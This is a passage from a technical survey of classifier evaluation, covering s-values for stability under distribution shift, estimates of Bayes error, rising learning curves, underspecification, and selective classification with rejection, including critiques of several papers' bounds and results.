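
This looks like a search over every possible distribution, but for the mean of a variable Z it reduces to finding a single number λ:

s = min over λ of E[exp(λZ)]

where the expectation is over P₀. To see why, take any P under which Z has mean zero. By Jensen's inequality, log E[exp(λZ)] is at least λ times the mean of Z under P, minus KL(P‖P₀). The first of these terms is zero, so exp(−KL(P‖P₀)) is at most E[exp(λZ)] for every λ. The two are equal when P weights each value z in proportion to exp(λz), with λ chosen to make the mean zero. That λ is also the minimiser, because the derivative of E[exp(λZ)] is zero there. With real data, the analyst replaces the expectation with the sample average.

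If Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the s-value is exp(−μ²/(2σ²)). Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say the threshold should depend on the expected shift. This is a demanding standard, since a normal variable meets it only if its mean is at least about one standard deviation from zero. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann extend the calculation to other parameters by replacing Z with the estimate plus each point's influence. Under this approximation, the Oregon estimate of 0.099 has an s-value of about 0.999, even though it is 5.5 standard errors from zero.

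Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the s-value with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets published in 1973. In all four, the fitted slope is 0.5 and its p-value is 0.00217.

| Dataset | Pattern | s-value, any shift | s-value, shift in x only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A noisy straight line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | A smooth curve that rises and then falls | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | An exact line, except for one outlier | 0 | 0 |
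| 4 | Ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19 | 0 | 0 |

The last column allows only covariate shift. When the parameter is a mean, the analyst can restrict the shift to a variable E by replacing Z in the formula with its average given E. In dataset 1 the straight line is correctly specified, so the slope doesn't change. In dataset 2 the line is misspecified, and giving more weight to larger x flattens the fit.

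The s-value of zero for dataset 3 appears to be wrong. If all the weight is on the outlier at x = 13 and its neighbour at x = 14, the slope is −3.9, so some less extreme weighting must give a slope of exactly zero. Any reweighting of 11 equally weighted points has exp(−KL) of at least 1/11, so the s-value should be at least 0.09. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that for parameters other than a mean, the search may find only a local optimum, which might explain the error.

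For dataset 4, the zero is correct but could mislead. The point at x = 19 is higher than all the others, so the slope is positive under any weighting that includes it. But without that point, there is no slope to estimate.

### How much shift a classifier can tolerate

Yu and colleagues list stability among the properties that researchers assess when they have no data from the target. The s-value formula for a mean gives one measure of a classifier's stability if Z is the loss on an input minus the highest average loss that the user will accept. The s-value then measures how small a shift would raise the classifier's average loss to that limit.

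If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the current error rate is p and the limit is q, the smallest shift has divergence

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This depends only on p and q, so when any shift is allowed, two classifiers with the same error rate get the same value. The measure is more informative when only the inputs may shift. The values for the three-region example, with a limit of 20%, are as follows.

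| Classifier | Current error | s-value, any shift | s-value, shift in region shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1 | 9.0% | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Optimal | 8.2% | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The classifier that always predicts 1 reaches the limit when region C grows from 1% to about 10% of the inputs and region B from 9% to about 20%. The optimal classifier reaches it only when region B grows to about 43%. Its errors there come from noisy labels, so no classifier could avoid them. The s-value doesn't separate this unavoidable error from the gap.

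### Inputs that the sample never contained

Dropping points and computing s-values both reweight the observed data, and reweighting cannot add inputs that are missing from the sample. Suppose a sample from the three-region example contains no points from region C but gives correct estimates of the error rates in A and B. The s-value for always predicting 1 is then about 0.67, the same as for the optimal classifier. No reweighting of that sample raises the estimated error rate above 40%, but the shift towards region C described earlier raises the actual rate to about 49%.

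## What measurements show where the optimal error is known or estimated

None of these reanalyses measures the gap, because that requires the Bayes error. Researchers can compute the Bayes error for synthetic data or estimate it from repeated labels. The level where a learning curve flattens out can be far from the Bayes error, so it is not a reliable estimate.

### Synthetic images

In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed the Bayes error of synthetic images. They generated the images with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a random vector z into an image x = T(z) through an invertible function T. The vectors for each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. Training adjusts T and these distributions until the images resemble a real dataset.

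The transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged. Since T is invertible, every image comes from exactly one z, so the class probabilities at an image are the same as at its z. The optimal classifier therefore makes the same errors on images as on vectors. (A function that sent two vectors to the same image could raise the Bayes error, because nobody could then tell them apart.)

For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is 1 − Φ(D/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and D is the distance between the means in standard deviations. There is no such formula for more classes, but the shared covariance makes the boundary between any two classes flat, which allows accurate numerical integration. Theisen and colleagues also varied the difficulty by multiplying every standard deviation by a "temperature" τ. If D = 2 at τ = 1, the Bayes error is 15.9%. Lowering τ to 0.5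 reduces the error to 2.3%, and raising τ to 2 increases it to 30.9%.

Classifiers trained on 60,000 synthetic images, as many as in the original training sets, came close to the optimum on easy versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The gap was larger on harder versions, as finite-sample theory would suggest, since label noise slows learning. At τ = 1, the temperature that best matches the real data, a Wide ResNet did much better than older architectures on synthetic Fashion-MNIST images but still had a substantial gap to the optimum. The same network was close to the best available on the real Fashion-MNIST.

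*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) repeats the measurement with newer architectures, on synthetic animal faces with a Bayes error of 0.23%. After training on 50,000 images, the error rates were 1.97% for ConvNeXt, 2.27% for ResNet-18, 2.32% for Swin and 3.0% for a vision transformer. Even the best made more than eight times as many errors as the optimal classifier. The paper reports that longer training closes the gap, which would mean that most of it is optimisation error.

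These gaps are exact only for the synthetic populations. Theisen and colleagues also used the synthetic Bayes error to estimate the Bayes error of the real dataset, and compared it with the lowest error rate published at the time.

| Dataset | Classes | Bayes error of the synthetic version | Lowest published error on the real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 0.76% | 0.99% |
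| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 62 | 16.4% | 24.0% |

In six of the eleven datasets that Theisen and colleagues examined, the published error was below the estimated optimal error. Small differences could come from luck or from overfitting to the test set, but the estimate for CIFAR-10 is eight times the published error, so the synthetic photographs must be harder to classify than the real ones. Theisen and colleagues found that the flow fitted CIFAR-10 poorly, probably because it had too few training images. They acknowledge that there is no obvious way to check how close a synthetic Bayes error is to the real one.

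### Estimates from repeated labels

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), Ishida, Yamane and colleagues estimate the Bayes error of two-class problems without modelling the inputs. They average min(c, 1 − c) over a sample of inputs, where c is an estimate of η(x). If every c is exact, the average is unbiased, and with 10,000 inputs it is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with 95% probability.

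In practice c is the share of annotators who chose label 1, and the estimate is then too low on average. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and ten annotators label the input. They usually split unevenly, which gives an estimate below 0.5. The average estimate is about 0.38 with ten annotators and about 0.44 with 50. With one annotator, the estimate is always zero. The bias is much smaller for inputs with a clear majority. At a true probability of 0.9, the average estimate from ten annotators is almost exactly 0.1.

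With ten annotators per input, the estimated Bayes error in the three-region example would average about 7.8% instead of the true 8.2%, with nearly all of the shortfall in region B. This shortfall is small relative to the Bayes error, but it would make the gap for the rule that always predicts 1 appear to be 1.2 points instead of 0.8.

Ishida and colleagues proposed a correction that removes the bias when the more probable label at each input is known. It averages the share of annotators who chose the less probable label, even where those annotators were the majority. But knowing the more probable label at every input means knowing the optimal classifier's predictions, which few people who need the estimate will have.

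Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, instead proved tighter limits on the bias. With m annotators, the underestimate at an input is at most the smaller of

η(1 − η) / (m|2η − 1|) and √(π/(2m))

so it shrinks like 1/m where one label is clearly more probable, and like 1/√m only near η = 1/2. For CIFAR-10 images sorted into two groups, animals and the rest, with about 50 labels each, they calculate that the bias is at most 0.28 points. The earlier bound had allowed 56 points, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 50%.

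The new limit is still more than five times the 0.05% error rate of a vision transformer on the same two groups. The calculation also uses that 0.05% as an upper limit on the Bayes error, but the transformer achieved it on CIFAR-10's original labels, which were produced by a different process from the annotators' labels.

### What disagreement between annotators measures

The difference between the two sets of labels became obvious when Ishida and colleagues compared classifiers with their estimate of the Bayes error. They sorted the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in four ways, and each time the transformer's error was below the estimate. Overfitting to the test set could not fully explain this, because the result also held on a newly collected test set.

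The more likely explanation is that the original and repeated labels were made differently. The CIFAR-10 team searched the internet for images of each class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove those that didn't belong. The repeated labels come from CIFAR-10H, a later dataset whose annotators saw only the small image and chose among ten classes. When Ishida and colleagues tested the transformer on labels drawn from these annotators, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. The transformer was therefore close to optimal at predicting the label a random annotator would choose, which is a different task from predicting the original label.

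One study collected new, repeated labels for Fashion-MNIST and sorted the clothes into two groups. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and a ResNet-18 had an error of 3.85% on labels from the same annotators. The estimate tends to be too low, so the gap is at most about 0.4 percentage points, apart from sampling error. But the new labels seem to be noisier than the original ones. The published ten-class error on the original labels is 3.09%, and merging ten classes into two can only remove errors, so the two-group Bayes error on those labels is no higher than about 3.1%.

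Whether disagreement counts as label noise thus depends on which label the classifier has to predict. If annotators carelessly mislabel 5% of clear images, the estimate is 5%, even though a classifier could identify every object. If they all mistake a rare breed of wolf for a dog, the estimate for those images is zero, even though every label is wrong. Disagreement measures the relevant noise only when the annotators' labels are produced in the same way, and from the same information, as the labels used to judge the classifier.

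Ushio and colleagues try to correct the mismatch with one label per input from the population of interest. Their method sorts the inputs by the share of annotators who chose label 1, then replaces the shares with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the population's labels in squared error. If the annotators' probabilities are known exactly and put the inputs in the same order as η, the resulting estimate converges to the Bayes error as the number of inputs grows. The method would correct for annotators who are too uncertain about every image, but not for those whose uncertainty about some images puts the images in the wrong order.

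Perfectly calibrated probabilities can still give a poor estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose two equally common classes never overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. Assigning probability 0.5 to every input is perfectly calibrated, since half of the inputs have label 1, but it gives an estimate of 50%. The choice of recalibration method also matters on real data. On CIFAR-10, every method that Ushio and colleagues tried gave a far more plausible estimate than the raw shares. On Fashion-MNIST, one method that grouped the inputs into 25 bins still gave an estimate well above the error of a trained ResNet.

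One test compared methods without knowing the true Bayes error by adding label noise with a known effect. Replacing a random share ρ of the labels with coin tosses changes the Bayes error from R\* to (1 − ρ)R\* + ρ/2, and a good estimate should change to match. The estimates from the sorting method and from Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the shares, matched this change consistently well across six datasets.

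Ishida and colleagues also estimated the Bayes error of predicting whether ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepts a paper. They converted the reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance, and obtained estimates between 6.8% for 2017 and 9.6% for 2022. Because the labels are the conference's decisions, the estimate measures how well the average score predicts a decision, not whether the decision was right. Ushio and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer accepts a bad paper or rejects a good one.

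### When more data makes the error worse

A learning curve plots a method's error, averaged over many possible training sets, against the number of training examples n. The curve can rise, contrary to what most people expect, even when the experiment is sound.

The earlier one-parameter example, with 90% of the inputs at x = 1 and 10% at x = 100, gives an extreme case. The better rule there has an error of 10% and the worse one 90%. But a single example at 100 outweighs up to 99 examples at 1, so with n ≤ 100 the method finds the better rule only if the sample contains no distant example. This has probability 0.9^n, and the expected error is

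0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9^n

The error rises from 18% with one training example to 62% with ten and almost 90% with fifty. Researchers call this dipping, because the error reaches its lowest point at some finite number of training examples and never returns to it. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) explain in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* that dipping requires both a misspecified model and training on a loss other than the error rate.

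They also showed that the expected loss can rise when neither training nor evaluation uses anything but that loss. In one of their examples, every label is 1, and the input is 0.1 except for one time in 100,000, when it is 1. The method fits a line through the origin by least squares. If the sample contains only inputs at 0.1, the slope is 10. The line is then exact at 0.1 and has a squared error of 81 at 1, so its expected loss is 0.00081. If the sample also contains one input at 1, that point pulls the slope down, and the squared error at 0.1 becomes

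0.81 / (1 + 0.01(n − 1))²

The chance of drawing such a sample is about n/100,000. At first, this chance grows faster than the additional inputs at 0.1 can correct the slope, so the expected loss rises from 0.00082 with one example to 0.00101 with a hundred. It then falls back to 0.00082 with ten thousand. The loss can rise without the error rate rising, because the slope is always positive and a classifier that used its sign would make no errors at any n.

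Loog and colleagues proved that, for linear models without a constant term trained on squared, absolute or hinge loss, every sample size n has some distribution on which one more example raises the expected loss. Regularisation does not always prevent such a rise, and in another of their examples a small penalty caused one. These results are consistent with the bounds that shrink with n, because a learning curve can rise while staying below a falling upper bound.

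A third pattern, peaking, is a temporary rise in error as n grows. The error of Fisher's linear discriminant, an early classifier, peaks when n is close to the number of features. Near that point the data barely determine the coefficients, so noise can make them very large. Neural network researchers call the same effect double descent.

### How often measured curves rise

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviewed the evidence and found that many learning curves follow a power law or an exponential, but no single formula fits them all. The large majority of curves in LCDB 1.0, the first large database of measured learning curves, were judged to be well behaved.

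Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, remeasured the curves at four times as many sample sizes, with 25 repetitions each. They tested whether any rise was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The results below are for 72 carefully selected datasets, without feature rescaling.

| Behaviour | Share of curves |
|---|---|
| Error rises significantly somewhere | 11.1% |
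| Error at the largest sample is above an earlier level (dipping) | 7.1% |
| Error rises to a peak and then falls (peaking) | 4.4% |
| Curve rises or is not convex | 14.3% |

The same tests flagged 8.1% of the older database's curves as rising or not convex. Yan and colleagues allow for up to 5% false positives, so the figure for peaking alone is not clearly above chance.

These averages combine methods with very different results. The tests flagged 1.5% of curves for decision trees, 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 28% for a simple neural network, 38% for linear discriminant analysis and 58% for a support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel. Standardising the features largely fixed the problem for the neural network but helped few other methods. The peak for linear discriminant analysis occurred when there were about as many examples as features, as theory predicts.

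The correction for multiple comparisons is strict, so the tests probably missed some small rises, but a curve that counts as dipping might recover with more data than the dataset contains. Yan and colleagues used default settings for each method and leave open whether tuning would remove the problem. Their data are tables rather than images or text, so the percentages don't carry over to large neural networks.

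### Why a plateau need not be the Bayes error

The level at which a curve flattens out depends on the method as well as the population. In the three-region example, the error of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier levels off well above the Bayes error. In the example with the distant inputs, the error levels off at 90%, although the Bayes error is zero. Approximation error accounts for 10 of those percentage points, and the surrogate loss accounts for the other 80.

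A curve can also look flat while it is still falling. If the gap shrinks like 0.1/ln n, it falls from 0.87 points at 100,000 examples to 0.72 points at a million. That 0.15-point improvement is too small to detect reliably with a test set of 10,000 examples, which has a standard error of 0.3 points when the error rate is near 10%. Other curves stay flat and then drop suddenly, as Yan and colleagues found with their neural network. When they extrapolated curves by fitting a power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times higher for curves that rise somewhere than for those that never do.

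On the synthetic animal faces, three quite different architectures had error rates of around 2%, within 0.4 points of one another. The Bayes error is known to be 0.23%, so most of their errors were avoidable. Without that figure, the similar error rates could easily have been mistaken for a limit set by the data.

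## What benchmark experiments show about shift and rejection

Classifiers with nearly equal error rates on held-out data can make very different mistakes after a distribution shift. The optimal error is unknown on most benchmarks, but researchers can still retrain a model, change its inputs and compare the results. They can also test whether a classifier is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong.

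### Models that differ only under shift

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out source data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on the validation images was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 percentage points. They found that accuracy under shift remained uncertain even among such closely matched models.

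In a genetics experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used a British medical database to predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that kept different variants. The models had similar errors on British test data but much more varied errors on people the database classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on British data was almost no help in finding one that worked well on the other population. The standard way of choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on British data but no better on the other population.

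More data of the same kind does not always help. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If that rate is 0.1 per day, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 fit the data equally well. In the standard model, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues showed that when the model is fitted to such early data, its forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting algorithm starts.

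In an analysis of simple neural networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, two networks with independently drawn weights have the same error on the source distribution, in the limit of large networks and samples. But a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error while hardly affecting the other.

The same thing can happen in the three-region example. If the training sample contains nothing from region C, two training runs may produce classifiers that predict different labels there. Their error rates on a held-out test are nearly the same, but differ by about 40 percentage points when region C makes up half of all inputs.

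*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) later extended the comparison to satellite images and to models that differ in more than their seed. It compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Each encoder was kept fixed while a linear classifier was trained on its features. Mean accuracy on clean images was 0.847 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.839 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

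When Lehmann and colleagues added moderately heavy artificial cloud, about 70% of the pairs of encoders kept their order of accuracy. With sensor noise at the same severity grade, only about 52% did, which is close to chance. But mean accuracy under that noise was only 0.15, so part of the change in order may be random variation among classifiers that had all nearly failed. Real shifts may also affect models more evenly. They cite EarthShift, a benchmark of changes in location, sensor and time, where all the models tested lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance.

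### The ideal accuracy–coverage curve

A classifier that makes many mistakes after a shift could still be useful if it rejected the right inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of ideal rejection. Their ideal system keeps the classifier's predictions but accepts every correct one before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without rejection is a, the ideal selective accuracy at coverage c is

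1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

For example, with a = 0.90, the ideal system makes no errors at any coverage up to 90%. At 95% coverage it must accept some wrong predictions, and its accuracy is 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%. The selective-classification gap, Δ(c), is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. It differs from the excess risk because it compares two ways of choosing which inputs to accept for the same classifier.

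When labels are noisy, no system can reach the ideal curve. In the three-region example, the optimal classifier has an accuracy of 91.8%. At 91% coverage, the best choice is to reject region B, which gives a selective accuracy of 94.9%. The ideal is 100%, so Δ is about 5 points even though both the classifier and the rejection rule are optimal. Reaching 100% would require predicting which individual labels in region A will be unusual.

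The area between the two curves summarises the gap over all coverages. This area depends on accuracy as well as on how well the system orders its predictions. If the system rejects inputs at random, its accuracy is a at every coverage, and the area is

∫ ideal(c) dc − a = (a − a ln a) − a = −a ln a

The value of −a ln a is 0.095 at accuracy a = 0.9 and 0.306 at a = 0.6. A drop in accuracy can therefore triple the area even when the ordering is random both before and after the drop. Dividing the measured area by −a ln a roughly corrects for this, giving 0 for the ideal ordering and 1 for a random one.

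Some researchers instead use the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This avoids the dependence on accuracy, but Rabanser and Papernot point out that a higher value does not always mean a better accuracy–coverage curve.

### A bound with five parts

Rabanser and Papernot bound the measured gap by a sum of five terms:

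Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

- ε_Bayes is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over the accepted inputs, which is the error of the optimal classifier there.
- ε_approx is meant to measure how far the trained classifier h is from optimal on the accepted inputs. Writing η_h(x) for the probability that h is right at x, they define it as the average of |η_h(x) − η(x)|.
- ε_rank is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It is the average of η_h over the inputs where η_h is highest, minus its average over the inputs that the system actually accepts at the same coverage.
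- ε_stat allows for a finite test set of n examples and shrinks like 1/√n.
- ε_misc covers incomplete optimisation and distribution shift.

The second term does not measure what it is meant to. Where h predicts 1, η_h equals η, so the term is zero even if the prediction is wrong. Where h predicts 0, η_h equals 1 − η, so the term is |1 − 2η|. Swapping the names of the two classes would therefore change the bound. In region C, where η = 0.1, the optimal prediction of 0 adds 0.8 to the term, while the wrong prediction of 1 adds nothing.

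With noisy labels, this can make the bound false. Suppose η = 0.1 at every input and h always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 0.1, so the ideal selective accuracy at 10% coverage is 1. The actual selective accuracy is 0.1 whichever inputs the system accepts, so the gap is 0.9. But ε_Bayes is 0.1, and ε_approx and ε_rank are both zero. Neither a larger test set nor perfect optimisation would remove the difference.

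Replacing η with max(η, 1 − η) in the second term repairs the bound. The term then measures the distance from the optimal classifier, and in the example it is 0.8. However, the first two terms now add up to the system's selective risk, which the gap can never exceed because the ideal accuracy is at most 1. The repaired bound therefore gives little information about the quality of the ordering. Without label noise, the population gap is exactly ε_rank and the other terms are unnecessary.

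An exact alternative is to split the population gap into ε_rank and the amount by which the best achievable ordering falls short of the ideal curve. A better confidence score can reduce the first part, but only a different classifier or less noisy labels can reduce the second. The five terms are not shares of the gap, but they are still useful as a list of things to check.

### Rescaling and reordering

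A classifier with several classes usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. The highest of these probabilities is the most common measure of confidence. Engineers often recalibrate it so that, for example, predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

If recalibration keeps the confidence scores in the same order, the system accepts the same inputs at every coverage, and the accuracy–coverage curve doesn't change. The earlier estimator that shrinks every probability nine-tenths of the way towards 1/2 is an extreme example. It orders the three regions perfectly, so its curve is the best possible for that population, but under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 it rejects everything. Recalibration would fix that decision. Such recalibration matters when someone sets the threshold from stated costs,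 but not when they set it from a desired coverage.

Some methods make the ordering worse. For example, sorting the scores into a few bins gives many inputs the same confidence, so the system has to choose among them arbitrarily.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, divides all class scores by the same number T before applying softmax. This preserves the order of the inputs' confidences when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has class scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the order reverses. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) states that order-preserving calibration cannot reduce the gap, but because temperature scaling can change the order, this claim does not fully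 cover it.

Two inputs swap places in the confidence ranking if their confidences cross anywhere between T = 1 and the chosen temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but a single crossing in that range is enough to reverse a pair. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

Experiments on the CIFAR-100 photographs compared four ways of scoring confidence across three network architectures. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap slightly. A deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five independently trained networks, reduced it most. An ensemble is usually also more accurate than its members, which by itself reduces the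 area, so better ordering may not account for all of the improvement.

They also trained a small network to predict, from a classifier's internal features, whether the classifier was about to make a mistake. If this second network does better than the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information missing from that confidence. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew during training for plain softmax and temperature scaling but hardly changed for the ensemble. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, it grew for every method except the ensemble. These results measure the change since the first round of training, so a value near zero doesn't prove that the second network had no advantage.

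Other experiments varied label noise and model capacity. "Two moons" is a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, one per class. Spreading the crescents until they overlapped lowered the accuracy–coverage curve, as did replacing a small neural network with logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary. Larger networks also came closer to the ideal curve than smaller ones on CIFAR-100 and on the car photographs.

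### What happens to the gap under shift

Rabanser and Papernot then changed the test inputs while keeping the classifier fixed. They sheared, rotated and moved the two crescents. They also used CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and fog. A third test used Camelyon17, in which a classifier has to recognise cancer in tissue images from a hospital that did not supply the training data. In each case the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the ideal, and on CIFAR-10C the shortfall grew with the severity of the corruption.

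The synthetic experiment is not covariate shift, although the paper describes it that way. When the crescents rotate by 30 degrees, each point keeps its label but moves to a new position, so η changes at many fixed positions. Even the optimal classifier for the source would make mistakes at those positions. The corrupted photographs fit the definition of covariate shift better, as long as the object remains recognisable. Severe corruption can destroy the information that determines the label, which raises the Bayes error.

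Accuracy fell along with the quality of the ordering, so part of the wider gap is the effect described by −a ln a. Rejection left many errors in place under shift, but the experiments do not separate the effect of a worse ordering from the effect of having more errors to order.

### Comparing rejection scores

Under covariate shift, the best order in which to accept inputs doesn't change, because the probability that a fixed classifier is right at x depends only on its prediction and η(x), and both stay the same. A confidence score that orders inputs perfectly on the source would therefore also do so on the target. Confidence scores fail because they are wrong at inputs that were rare or absent in training, where ordering mistakes didn't noticeably hurt performance.

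An ensemble can detect some of these inputs when its training runs disagree. If the training data don't determine the label in region C, some runs may predict 1 there and others 0, and the average probability falls towards 1/2. But if all the runs extrapolate in the same way, the ensemble won't detect these inputs. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat differences between runs as a conservative indicator of what the training data leave undetermined.

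Ensembles also have drawbacks that can outweigh their benefits. Rabanser tested rejection with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one example. Networks trained on the same data must share one privacy allowance, so each network in an ensemble needs more noise. The best method in these tests trained one network and measured how much its predictions changed between intermediate versions. With weak or moderate privacy protection, rejecting 20% to 30% of inputs was generally enough to recover the accuracy of a model trained without privacy. On CIFAR-10, however, the private models had to reject more than 70%.

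When confidence is misleading, a system can instead reject inputs that are far from the training data, a form of novelty rejection. This would reject inputs from region C if the training sample missed that region, but it would also reject unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles correctly, and it doesn't address noisy labels in familiar regions.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, describes two attempts to improve on plain confidence. Liang and colleagues (2024) developed confidence scores for covariate and label shift. Heng and Soh (2025) start from the result that the best acceptance rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how common an input is among correct predictions with how common it is among wrong ones. If q(x) is the probability that the classifier is right at x, and a is its overall accuracy, Bayes'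 rule gives

p(x | right) / p(x | wrong) = [q(x) / (1 − q(x))] × [(1 − a) / a]

The last factor is the same for every input, so this ratio ranks inputs the same way as q(x) and agrees with the optimal rejection rule described earlier. The ratio is again hard to estimate where there are few training examples. Heng and Soh combine distance from the training data, which helps with unfamiliar inputs, with the classifier's class scores, which help with ambiguous ones. They found this combination more robust under covariate shift.

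### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested rejection on four satellite and aerial datasets. They applied three corruptions (cloud with shadow, sensor noise, and blur from the satellite's motion) at five severities. At the highest severity, cloud covered the whole image. They rejected the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy improved on the rest. The improvement shrank towards zero as corruption increased. For four encoders it became slightly negative, which means the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones.

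Part of this decline follows from the drop in accuracy. When accuracy a is below 90%, rejecting 10% of predictions can raise accuracy on the rest by at most a/0.9 − a, or a/9, even if every rejected prediction is wrong. Mean accuracy was 0.84 on clean images and 0.15 under the heaviest cloud, so the largest possible gain fell from 9.3 points to 1.7. When 85% of predictions are wrong, rejecting 10% of all predictions can remove at most about 12% of the errors.

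The area below the ideal curve is a fairer measure because it includes every coverage level. The table compares it with the area for a random ordering at the same mean accuracy. The comparison is approximate because accuracy differs between encoders and datasets.

| Corruption | Mean accuracy | Area below the ideal curve | Area for a random ordering | Measured area as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
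| None | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Heaviest motion blur | 0.47 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

Even under the heaviest cloud, confidence still ranked predictions better than chance, but it had lost most of its usefulness. The result for a fixed 10% rejection rate exaggerates this decline. An operator would need to reject nearly all images this cloudy.

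Averaged over the three corruptions, about 10% of predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9, and came from images whose features had moved more than the median amount. The share was 14% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those trained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that training on satellite images makes features change less under corruption, which keeps confidence high. Their evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, has stable features but was the least overconfident.

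Recalibrating on clean images with temperature scaling did not help at cloud severity 3, where the average calibration error of the satellite-trained encoders went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat at that severity, but for one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Each ensemble combined five linear classifiers trained on the same fixed features, so it could not capture uncertainty about the features and was a weaker test of ensembles than five separately trained networks would be. A Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier explicitly, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

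### Video questions with fewer frames

Ortiz instead removed information from the inputs by reducing the number of video frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that accepts images and text, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. It first received 15 to 18 frames from each video and then 6. The system rejected every answer whose stated confidence was below a threshold.

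| Frames | Error without a threshold | Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | Selective risk at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

When the model lost about two-thirds of its frames, its mean confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804. This 2.8-point drop was nearly as large as the 3.8-point drop in accuracy. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient, but the number of frames is a poor measure of the information needed to answer, because neighbouring frames are often similar and many questions need only one.

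The threshold also remained useful with fewer frames, because it rejected more answers and the error rate on the accepted ones stayed at about 9%. Ortiz writes that keeping the original risk requires a much stricter threshold, but in these results the same threshold kept it, with coverage ten points lower. With only 191 and 161 accepted answers, however, the true selective risks could differ by about six points in either direction.

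A second measure of confidence supports Ortiz's conclusion better. In separate runs, the model replied with a single letter, and Ortiz used the probability it gave to that letter as its confidence. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while mean confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy grew from about 5 points to about 9. The result was similar when the model saw only frames from the second half.

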